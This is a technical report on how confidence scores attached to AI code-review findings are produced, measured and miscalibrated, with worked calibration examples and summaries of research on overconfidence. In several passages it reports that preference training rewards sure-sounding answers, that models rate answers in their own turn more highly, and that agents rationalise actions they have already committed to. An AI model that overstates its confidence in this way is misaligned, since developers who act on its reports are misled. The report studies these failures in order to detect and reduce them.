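# Confidence scores on automated review findings: why they mislead and what else a decision needs

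## What a confidence score on a review finding is supposed to mean

Automated code review uses software to check a proposed code change for problems before it takes effect. Older tools compare the code with fixed rules. Newer ones rely on large language models, which are trained on text and code and can describe in ordinary sentences what may be wrong. Each reported problem, such as a suspected bug at a given line, is called a finding.

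A language model can describe a bug in fluent and specific terms where the code is sound, and developers spend time checking these false findings. Many review systems therefore attach a confidence score to each finding, a number that should express how likely the finding is to be correct. The system posts findings that score above a threshold as comments on the change and hides the rest. In some systems, a high score can also block the change or send it to a specialist.

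The obvious reading of a score of 90 is that the finding has a 90% chance of being correct. Checking this takes many findings, because any single problem either exists or does not. About nine in ten of the findings that score 90 should prove real. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) compare this to weather forecasting, where a forecast of 70% is reliable if it rains on 70% of the days that receive it. With scores this reliable, they argue, a development team could accept high-scoring code after a light review, examine the middle range more closely and reject the lowest-scoring code. They studied code written by models, but the same reasoning applies to findings.

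### From candidate to comment

One widely installed reviewer is the code-review plugin for Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. The plugin page, Anthropic's *Code Review*, shows about 438,000 installs and describes five independent reviewers, a confidence scale from 0 to 100 and a default cutoff of 80. The plugin reviews pull requests, which developers on GitHub use to propose changes for colleagues to inspect before merging. It consists largely of instructions to Claude, Anthropic's language model. skills.sh, a public directory of such instructions, has a copy called *pr-code-review* that sets out every step.

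The plugin's README, Boris Cherny's *Code Review Plugin*, contains a sample comment that can serve as a running example. The comment reports a memory leak in login code that stores temporary data for OAuth, a protocol for signing in through another service, and never clears that data.

First, an agent, meaning a run of the model with its own instructions and tools, stops the review if the pull request is closed, still a draft, too simple to need review or already reviewed. Other agents find the project's CLAUDE.md files, which contain the team's rules for Claude, and summarise the change. Then the five reviewers start in parallel. One compares the change with the CLAUDE.md rules, one scans the changed lines for obvious bugs, one reads the history of the modified code, one works from comments on earlier pull requests, and one works from comments in the code. (The README describes four reviewers,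 with the same scoring and cutoff.) The bug scan would probably be the one to flag the memory leak. At this stage the leak is only a candidate finding, which consists of a description of the problem and a reason for flagging it.

For each candidate finding, the plugin starts an agent separate from the reviewer that raised it. This agent receives the pull request, the description of the problem and the list of CLAUDE.md files, and returns a score from 0 to 100. In the skills.sh copy, the reviewers run on Sonnet, a mid-sized Claude model, and the scorers on Haiku, a smaller one. The instructions also forbid building or type-checking the program, on the ground that other tools do this separately, so the scorer "verifies" a finding by reading.

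Suppose the scorer returns 85 for the memory leak. The plugin drops every candidate below 80, rechecks that the pull request is eligible, and posts a comment with a link to the relevant lines. If the scorer had returned 78, the developer would not have seen the finding. A team can change the cutoff by editing one sentence in the command file, but choosing a good value requires data on how the scores behave.

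### Two questions in one number

The scorer uses a rubric that describes five points on the scale. For each point, the table below separates the requirements about whether the problem exists from the other requirements.

| Score | Does the problem exist? | Other conditions in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No: a false positive that fails light scrutiny | Or the problem is older than the pull request |
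| 25 | Perhaps; the agent could not verify it | If it concerns style, no CLAUDE.md rule names it |
| 50 | Yes, the agent verified it | Possibly a nitpick or rare in practice; not very important |
| 75 | Very likely, after a double check | Very important and bound to occur in practice, or a CLAUDE.md rule names it |
| 100 | Definitely | Will occur frequently |

The levels mix likelihood with importance, most clearly in the step from 50 to 75. The agent has verified that a finding at 50 is real, while a finding at 75 is "very likely" real, which is if anything a weaker claim. The two levels differ in how much the problem matters. Cherny's shorter labels in the README also separate them by importance, with 50 as "real but minor" and 75 as "real and important."

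The bottom of the scale is odd in a similar way, because a bug that certainly exists but was in the code before the pull request gets 0, the same score as a bug the reviewer imagined. A 0 therefore doesn't show whether the bug exists, though leaving old bugs out of a review may be sensible.

This matters when a team checks the scores. A misspelt word in a log message is clearly real but minor, so it scores 50 under the rubric. If the team collects a hundred such findings and counts how many were real, all of them will be, and the scorer will look badly underconfident even though it followed its instructions exactly. If the team instead counts how many were real and worth fixing, the result will depend on who decides what is worth fixing. The team can test the scores either way, but it has to choose beforehand, because the rubric doesn't specify which to count.

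Combining confidence and severity in one score loses information that a decision needs. A possible data-loss bug that the scorer could not verify gets 25 and a misspelt word gets 50, so the misspelling ranks first. Separate numbers, or a number and a label, would avoid this. Anthropic's later hosted review service tags severity separately, according to the *Code Review* documentation.

The cutoff also fits poorly with the rubric. The scorer may return any number from 0 to 100, but the rubric describes only five values. Its description of 75 begins "Highly confident", yet a finding with that score falls below the cutoff of 80 and never reaches the developer. If the scorer uses only the five described values, only findings scored 100 get through, and any cutoff from 76 to 100 has the same effect. Cherny tells the plugin's users that "Issues ≥80 are usually correct" but gives no measured rate.

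Another copy of the command, skills.sh's *code-review*, appears to come from a later version and has no numerical score. Instead, a second agent re-examines each suspected bug, and the plugin discards any that the agent does not validate. This removes the false precision of a figure like 85, but the instructions still set a cutoff of some kind, since the agent should validate a problem only "with high confidence".

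### Four ways to get a score

The plugin gets its confidence score by asking the model for one. Researchers call this verbalized confidence; this report calls it stated confidence. The model reads a question and a proposed answer, or a pull request and a finding, and writes a number or a phrase. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), which introduced the method under the name "verbalized probability", gives "61%" and "medium confidence" as examples. The method is practical because it works with any model that produces text, including commercial models whose internal workings the user cannot see. But the model writes "85" by the same process by which it writes the finding, and nothing in that process ties the number to how often the model has been right before.

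A confidence score can be computed from token probabilities, without asking the model to state a number. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. Software with access to these probabilities can combine them into a score, which depends heavily on the method used. For example, if four tokens in a five-token output have probability 0.99 and one has 0.30, the average is 0.85 and the minimum is 0.30. The product, which is the probability of the whole sequence, is 0.29. Because the product shrinks as outputs get longer, researchers often correct it for length, which gives 0.78 here.

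Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, compared scores of this sort on three tasks in which models revise existing code. The minimum did best across all the tasks and all 14 models. Their explanation is that most tokens in a revision are routine, and an average obscures the few decisions that determine whether the revision is correct. Something similar probably applies to findings. If a finding claims that a function "never" releases its memory, most of its words are routine, and its correctness depends mainly on "never".

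A deeper problem is that token probability measures how expected the text was, and expected text can be wrong. When Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, complete thousands of lines of code, only 52% of the completions with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests. Correct findings can also score low, because a reviewer can phrase the same finding in dozens of ways and the model has to divide its probability among them. Each phrasing then looks unlikely even if the model's internal evidence for the bug is strong.

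Asking the model whether its finding is true or false avoids the problem of phrasing. The software shows the model the code and the finding, then reads the probability of the token "True", which papers usually call P(True). Spiess and colleagues also used a normalised form, because a model may give some probability to other replies. If "True" has probability 0.60 and "False" 0.20, the raw score is 0.60 and the normalised score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The method needs a second call to the model and, like token probability, access to numbers that not every provider exposes.

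The remaining approach is to run the review several times and count how often the same finding comes back. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the launch version of Bugbot, the review tool from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. It made eight passes over each change, each with the parts of the change in a different random order, which pushed the model towards different lines of reasoning. The software then grouped similar bugs and discarded those found in only one pass. A finding from six of the eight passes has an agreement of 0.75, which can be treated as a score.

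Measuring agreement between passes doesn't require access to probabilities or trust in the model's own figures. It does take several times as much computing, and it requires a way to tell when two differently worded reports describe the same bug. A more serious limitation is that the fraction of passes reporting a bug measures only repeatability. If the model misunderstands a library function, it may misunderstand it in all eight passes. After the vote, Cursor sent the surviving bugs to another model to catch false positives. The company later replaced the fixed passes with an agent that chooses what to investigate.

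Other methods of producing a confidence score include separate models trained to predict whether an answer is correct and small classifiers that work on a model's internal states (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, *Calibration Is Not Enough*, 2026). Every method outputs a number between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100, and the same tests apply to all of them.

### Checking scores against outcomes

In a hypothetical example of these tests, a team collects 400 candidate findings before applying any cutoff. Experienced developers determine whether each reported problem exists, without judging its importance. The team then sorts the findings into four groups by confidence score.

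| Mean score | Findings | Real | Share real | Score minus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 120 | 84 | 70% | 25 points |
| 85 | 80 | 44 | 55% | 30 points |
| 65 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 25 points |
| 25 | 100 | 12 | 12% | 13 points |
| All: 68 | 400 | 180 | 45% | 23 points |

Calibration is the agreement between scores and outcomes. If a score is perfectly calibrated, a finding with score *p* has probability *p* of being real, for every value of *p*. A reliability diagram plots the share of real findings in each group against the group's score, so a calibrated score produces points along the diagonal. In the example, the points for all four groups lie below the diagonal, which means the reviewer is overconfident in each group.

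The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one figure. It is the average distance between score and outcome, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_g-\mathrm{conf}_g\bigr|$$

In the formula, *G* is the number of groups, *n<sub>g</sub>* the number of findings in group *g*, *N* the total number of findings, acc<sub>*g*</sub> the share of the group's findings that are real, and conf<sub>*g*</sub> the group's mean score as a fraction. For the 400 findings this gives 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.23. Weighted by group size, the average gap between a group's mean score and its share of real findings is therefore 23 percentage points. The result depends partly on the grouping, because a group that contains both overrated and underrated findings can look accurate on average.

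Discrimination is a separate property, the score's ability to rank real findings above false ones, whatever the numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

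The example has 180 real and 220 false findings, which make 39,600 pairs of one real and one false finding. If we treat all scores within a group as equal, the real finding ranks higher in 25,488 pairs and ties in 8,064. Counting each tie as half gives (25,488 + 4,032) / 39,600, or about 0.75. The share of real findings also rises steadily from the lowest group to the highest. A developer with time for only some of the findings would do well to start with the highest-scored ones.

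ECE and AUROC can come apart completely. Suppose the reviewer gave every finding a score of 45, the overall percentage of real ones. Its ECE would be zero, since 45% of the findings that score 45 are real, and the score would be useless for choosing among them. The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way because it compares each score with its own outcome before averaging:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

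Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the score of finding *i* as a fraction, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the finding is real and 0 if it is false. A lower result is better, and large errors count much more than small ones. A false finding with a score of 0.95 adds about 0.90 to the sum, while one with a score of 0.25 adds about 0.06.

Spiess and colleagues use the constant score just described as a baseline. Its Brier score is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which in the example is 0.45 × 0.55, or just under 0.25. The reviewer's own scores, again taking each group at its mean, have a Brier score of just under 0.26. This is slightly worse than giving all four hundred findings a score of 45, because the penalty for overconfidence outweighs the benefit of a respectable ranking. Replacing the scores 95, 85, 65 and 25 with the observed rates of 70, 55, 40 and 12 would lower the Brier score to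 about 0.20 without changing the order of the findings or the AUROC.

A score can do well on all these measures even if it ignores everything specific to the finding. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and scored every answer only by the difficulty of its question. Right and wrong answers to the same question therefore got identical scores, yet the ECE was 0.01 and the AUROC was 0.83. The equivalent in code review would be a score based on how bug-prone a file is. It could perform well over a whole codebase without helping to distinguish a real finding from a false one in the same file.

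Once a cutoff is applied to the scores, precision and recall describe the resulting decisions. With the plugin's default cutoff of 80, the example reviewer posts the top two groups, which contain 200 findings, 128 of them real. Precision, the share of reported findings that are real, is 64%. Recall, the share of real problems that the reviewer reports, is 128 out of 180, or 71%. The other 52 real problems score below the cutoff and are not posted. This recall figure is somewhat high because it leaves out any bug that never became a candidate.

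The false positive rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Of the 220 candidates that turned out to be false, 72 pass the cutoff, a rate of 33%. People easily confuse this with the share of posted comments that are wrong, which is 72 out of 200, or 36%. The two figures are close here but can differ widely. If every harmless change in a large codebase counts as a sound item, a reviewer can have a very low false positive rate and still post mostly false comments.

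The 200 posted findings have a mean score of 91. A developer who read each score as the percent chance that the finding is correct would expect about 18 findings to be wrong, but 72 are.

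## Why models state more confidence than their accuracy supports

The 400 findings in the worked example are hypothetical, but published measurements usually show the same pattern: confidence scores are well above the share of answers that are correct. Most of these measurements come from general question answering, where researchers can check thousands of answers against a key. Code review rarely has such a key, so the results apply to it by analogy, and some experiments resemble a reviewer's task more closely than others.

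### Hard questions and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. Across all the sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% but got 79% right.

That nine-point gap includes both overconfidence and underconfidence. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy was only 58.6%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. In the test closest to a reviewer's task, each model was given a question with a ready-made answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were overconfident here too, and about half of the answers had been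 deliberately fabricated.

Comparing different subjects can't isolate the effect of difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval. They give the model a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables give the real chance for any guess. Guessing within 20 years is easy, especially if the person has already reached 80, while guessing within one year is hard for a person of almost any age. The models' average stated confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true figure was 92.0%.

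Between those two extremes, the real chance of success rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, in which difficulty affects accuracy directly, but confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less with difficulty. Confidence therefore ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

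A code reviewer with this tendency would be too cautious about unused variables, which are easy to identify, and much too sure about timing errors between threads. A score of 85 would mean different things for the two kinds of bug. A calibration check that pools all findings could miss this.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the real chance of success was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, stated 79.8% confidence on average when its real chance of success was 53.0%, and its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Chat models also gave a multiple of five in 91.4% of their answers, so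 many of their scores were coarser than a 0 to 100 scale suggests.

### Scores that barely move

On LifeEval, stated confidence at least rose with the chance of being right, but that relationship nearly disappears in some small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier measurements on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. When simply asked for a percentage, these models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

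*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how well 13 models judged their own work. Each model wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the one it preferred and stated its confidence in the choice. A choice counted as right if the majority of a panel of three other AI models judged the same solution better. Over 17,420 choices, average confidence was only 0.005 higher for right choices than for wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and question set, the model was more confident on average when it was wrong.

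This study counts a choice as "right" if it agrees with the panel, which may be mistaken. The choice can also be close to arbitrary if both solutions are good. But the gap was still only 0.008 when the researchers kept just the cases in which all three judges agreed, and 38% of the choices with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong. The choice of models is a more serious limit. Eleven of the 13 had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the large models behind commercial reviewers.

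A good average calibration score can hide overconfidence. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in the study, at 0.199. About 54% of its scores were near 50%, and it was right on 49% of those choices, so these scores were well calibrated. Another 44% were near 98.5%, but it was right on only 58% of those choices. A system that acted on every score above 90% would use only the second group and be wrong 42% of the time.

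*Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) is the closest of these studies to automated review. It describes PROBE, a Cisco system that reads a record of Wi-Fi traffic, called a packet capture, and reports what went wrong and which packets show it. Two engineers reviewed some of the 87 test captures, which made 104 cases. Of the confidence scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its draft diagnoses, 71% were exactly 0.95. The scores were barely better than chance at detecting drafts that needed review, with an AUROC of 0.57.

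The researchers replaced the stated score with one that software computes from the drafts:

$$C = 0.75\,(0.40\,E + 0.30\,S_{\text{frames}} + 0.30\,S_{\text{verdict}}) + 0.25\,A$$

*E* is the share of cited packets that exist in the capture, multiplied by the share of evidence items that the draft marks as supporting its verdict. The two *S* terms measure how far three separate runs agree on the key packets and on the verdict. *A* measures agreement with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model from another developer. The formula doesn't use any model's stated confidence in its own answer.

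The new score ranged widely, from 0.075 to 0.625, but it predicted errors no better, with an AUROC of 0.55 for the diagnoses that the runs chose by majority vote. The runs often agreed on the wrong verdict. All 104 cases were confirmed faults, yet the vote labelled half of them "no issue found" or "insufficient evidence", compared with 21% for a single draft. Agreement measures repeatability, as with the repeated passes in Cursor's Bugbot, and here the runs were repeatedly too cautious.

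The full system adds a step in which a stronger model compares all the candidate diagnoses with the packets. The system made four errors in 100 cases. The computed score predicted these errors worse than chance (AUROC 0.41), but four errors are too few to support a conclusion. Henry and colleagues suggest using the score to identify ambiguous captures, but this still needs to be tested against an independent measure of ambiguity. Their stated rule was to accept a diagnosis automatically if it scored 0.70 or above. The highest observed score was 0.625, so every case would have gone to a person.

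PROBE also didn't test the error that matters most in code review, which is reporting a problem that doesn't exist. Every capture in its test set contained a real fault, so the study couldn't measure how the stated or the computed score behaves when a model makes that error.

### What post-training rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. If a certain token follows a passage 70% of the time, the model does best by giving it a probability of 70%. This stage therefore rewards calibration directly, and the resulting base model usually has well-calibrated token probabilities.

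Developers then train the base model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This stage, called post-training, often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. This procedure does not require that answers the model gives with 80% confidence be correct 80% of the time.

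A model's incentive to state accurate confidence can depend on how training scores its answers. Suppose 60% of a reviewer's findings of a certain kind are correct. If training penalised its stated confidence by the Brier formula, the average penalty would be 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for a score of 0.60, and 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95², or about 0.36, for a score of 0.95. The accurate score would therefore receive the lower penalty. Now suppose training instead rewards the response preferred by a human rater, who can't check the code and chooses the one that sounds surer. Then 0.95 is rewarded over 0.60 every time, including the 40% of cases in which the finding is false.

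Leng and colleagues found that reward models often favour high-confidence responses whether or not they are correct, as summarised in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). The paper also cites Xiao and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which a model trained on preferences puts too much probability on the favoured answer and neglects alternatives that might be right.

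Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect of post-training on six openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They also ran the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

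In the first experiment, confidence was the probability that the model gave to each answer letter. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the chat template and 0.22 with it. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points over the same steps. The tuned models answered more questions correctly, but their confidence was a worse guide to when they were wrong. Most of the increase in ECE came from tuning rather than from the chat template.

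They then asked about the answers directly, in three ways. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Method | ECE, base model | ECE, tuned model in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Choice of seven phrases, "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Post-training made every method worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the base models were already poor at stating a percentage. The levels in the last three rows also reflect a demanding test. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, and only one is correct, so a model that gives every option high confidence does very badly. This test is closer to a reviewer's situation than ordinary question answering is, because a pool of candidate findings may contain many false ones.

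### A model's own answers

In their main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the model rate the chance that an answer was correct. They kept the answer the same but changed who appeared to have given it, by placing it in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's.

With all three methods, confidence was higher for answers in the model's own turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for the verbal scale. Expected calibration error was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The pattern also appeared on open-ended questions, school mathematics and a test of common misconceptions. GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, stated percentages 11 points higher for answers in its own turn.

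The researchers call this an "ownership bias". They note that sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. They attribute the bias to the model treating the fact that it gave an answer as a sign that the answer was good.

However, the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, including options it might never have picked. The effect therefore seems to depend on where the answer appears in the conversation, not on whether the model actually produced it. In the percentage test, the question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the wording may explain part of that difference.

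A similar bias may affect agents that take actions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking agents for their confidence and found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to justify an action they have already committed to rather than criticise it. The experiments do not isolate that cause, but it fits the ownership result.

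The simplest code review design, in which the model writes a finding and scores it in the same response, is the most exposed to this bias because the model is rating text in its own turn. Asking for the score in a follow-up message has the same problem, because the finding is still in one of the model's own turns. The Claude Code plugin avoids this by using separate scoring agents. Teams with a simpler reviewer can get the same separation by starting a new conversation for scoring and presenting the finding as someone else's.

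A separate scorer doesn't remove overconfidence. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models rated fabricated answers too highly even though the answers came from outside the conversation. A scorer from the same model family as the reviewer may also share its misunderstandings and confirm its false findings.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration and average confidence but not AUROC, so it isn't known whether moving the answer also improves the ranking of findings. It does change the stated confidence, and an 18-point drop would take a finding from 85 to 67, where a cutoff of 80 would hide it. No fixed correction would work for every model, because the difference in stated percentages ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

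### Where the number forms

Some researchers have traced stated confidence inside models whose internals they can inspect. At each token it reads or writes, a model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers that later positions can use. Researchers can change these states and check which changes affect the stated score.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model works out its confidence when someone requests it or earlier. They mainly used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The decisive position was the line break directly after the answer. When they replaced the model's internal state there with one from a question that had received low confidence, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. A state from a high-confidence question raised it.

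They also blocked the position that produces the score from attending to certain parts of the text. Blocking attention to the question and answer changed the score in about 10% of cases, the same as blocking attention to an irrelevant token. With a short prompt, blocking attention to the line break after the answer changed about 21% of scores. The model apparently computes a confidence estimate as it produces the answer, stores it just afterwards and retrieves it when asked for a score.

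The stored judgement reflects more than how expected the words were, since token probabilities explained only about 10% of the variation in stated confidence. It also contains useful information, as Gemma's stated confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the answer's average token probability.

If reviewers work in the same way, adding "rate your confidence" to the end of a review will mostly retrieve a judgement the model has already made, rather than make it check the code again. However, the main experiments did not let the model reason in writing before it gave a score. A model that first works through the code in writing could revise its judgement.

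Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that a model's internal state contains a better signal of its accuracy than the confidence it states, which does not reflect that signal. In three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they trained a simple formula called a linear probe to predict from the internal state how often the model would answer a question correctly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe could predict the confidence that the model would state. The two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the internal state, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation).

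The way Miao and Ungar asked for the rating made a large difference. When the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in one response, the directions opposed each other, with a similarity as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". This is another reason to separate scoring from reviewing, although rating a question in advance differs somewhat from judging a finished finding. They also built a correction that moves the stated confidence towards the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Teams that use a commercial model can't apply it because they can't access the model's internal states.

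In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer with the correct one. In some cases stated confidence then dropped sharply, so the model had been surer of its own mistake than of the correct answer. The researchers compared internal activity in the two versions and traced the inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing fewer than 1% of the connections between components eliminated about three quarters of the signal.

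Adjusting ten of these components reduced overconfidence. On one set of trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B. For Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest intervention reduced it from 0.57 to 0.02, but a gentler one with an ECE of 0.06 had a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). This may be because the strongest intervention pushed most scores towards a single value near the model's overall accuracy. As the earlier example of a constant score of 45 showed, that gives a very low ECE but doesn't help anyone choose between findings.

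### Results on newer models

Recent large models are more accurate, but only some are better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests stated confidence on a private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, had the worst, 0.367. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

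*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of agents that answer questions, found that two leading models from that year differed considerably in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. On straightforward questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 83% of the time. On questions with buried evidence, it gave 118 of its 123 answers a score of 90 or more, and 81% of those 118 were right. A cutoff of 90 would have filtered out almost none of its answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the straightforward questions and mildly overconfident on the others.

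Much harder problems produced a much larger gap. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then attempted them all. The researchers removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs.

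| Stated chance | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have received for stating a 50% chance on every conjecture. The scores still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 24% of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 7% of the rest. A mathematician with limited computing time would have benefited from following the ranking while ignoring the stated percentages.

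The study's design makes the gap look larger than it would on an ordinary set of problems. The model picked the conjectures itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. It was also predicting future success, whereas a reviewer scores a finding that already exists. But a reviewer can produce a similar selection effect if it reports only its high-confidence suspicions.

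GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 already have successors, and calibration results for those are scarce. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, publishes a related measurement. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test of the same name with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test lets a model decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

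In October 2026 the firm launched version 1.1 of the test with results for 86 models, dropping questions that had become too easy. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the best overall scores, but three other models had the lowest hallucination rates. The lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that would review code poorly.

These rates don't measure calibration, because they involve no stated confidence and leave out every question the model answers correctly. A model could get a perfect rate by declining every question.

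The rates still matter to a team that changes models, because a new model can give a larger share of wrong answers even if it can answer just as many questions correctly. Suppose two models can each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 300, a model with a 10% rate gives 30 wrong answers and one with a 50% rate gives 150, and both decline the rest. Wrong answers then make up about 4% of the first model's answers and 18% of the second's.

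If the same pattern holds in code review, the second model will also produce many more false candidates than the first. A cutoff of 80 that removed most of the first model's false findings could let many of the second's through, even if the scorer stayed the same. A team that changes the model behind its reviewer needs to recheck the cutoff on the new model's findings.

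## How the wording of the question changes the score

The same model can also give different scores when only the request for a score changes. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, that uses a language model to write rules for detecting attacks on websites. Its developers found that asking the model how confident it was in a rule didn't help, but asking a separate judge about particular faults produced a score good enough to filter rules.

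### Asking about specific faults

RuleForge writes a rule from the description of a publicly disclosed vulnerability. One such vulnerability, in an add-on for the work-tracking program Jira, lets an attacker read private files by putting `../../` in a web request. RuleForge's rule flags any request that goes to the add-on's address and contains those characters. A rule like this can miss attacks or flag innocent requests. Flagging innocent requests is worse for Amazon because it marks ordinary users as attackers.

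For each vulnerability, the system writes five candidate rules and can revise each one up to five times. The candidates go through a series of checks:

1. The model invents seven malicious and three harmless requests, and the rule must classify at least eight of the ten correctly. The margin allows for mistakes in the invented requests.
2. A judge, which is a separate call to a language model, scores the rule.
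3. RuleForge runs the rule on up to five billion records of real web traffic, where it should match between 10 and 500 internet addresses.
4. The system looks these addresses up in records of known attackers. The rule passes if more than 70% of them have a malicious label.
5. A security engineer reviews the rule.

At one point the developers had the model state its confidence as part of writing the rule. Its scores all fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and did not usefully separate good rules from bad ones.

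The judge in the second check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasons in writing and then answers two narrower questions. It estimates the probability that the rule misses some of the malicious requests in the vulnerability description, and the probability that the rule targets something that merely accompanies the attack. A rule that flagged every visit to the Jira add-on would have the second problem. RuleForge subtracts each probability from 1 to get a sensitivity score and a specificity score, then multiplies them to get the overall confidence score. If the judge gives 0.2 for missed attacks and 0.1 for a wrong target, the sensitivity score is 0.8, the specificity score is 0.9, and the overall confidence score is 0.72.

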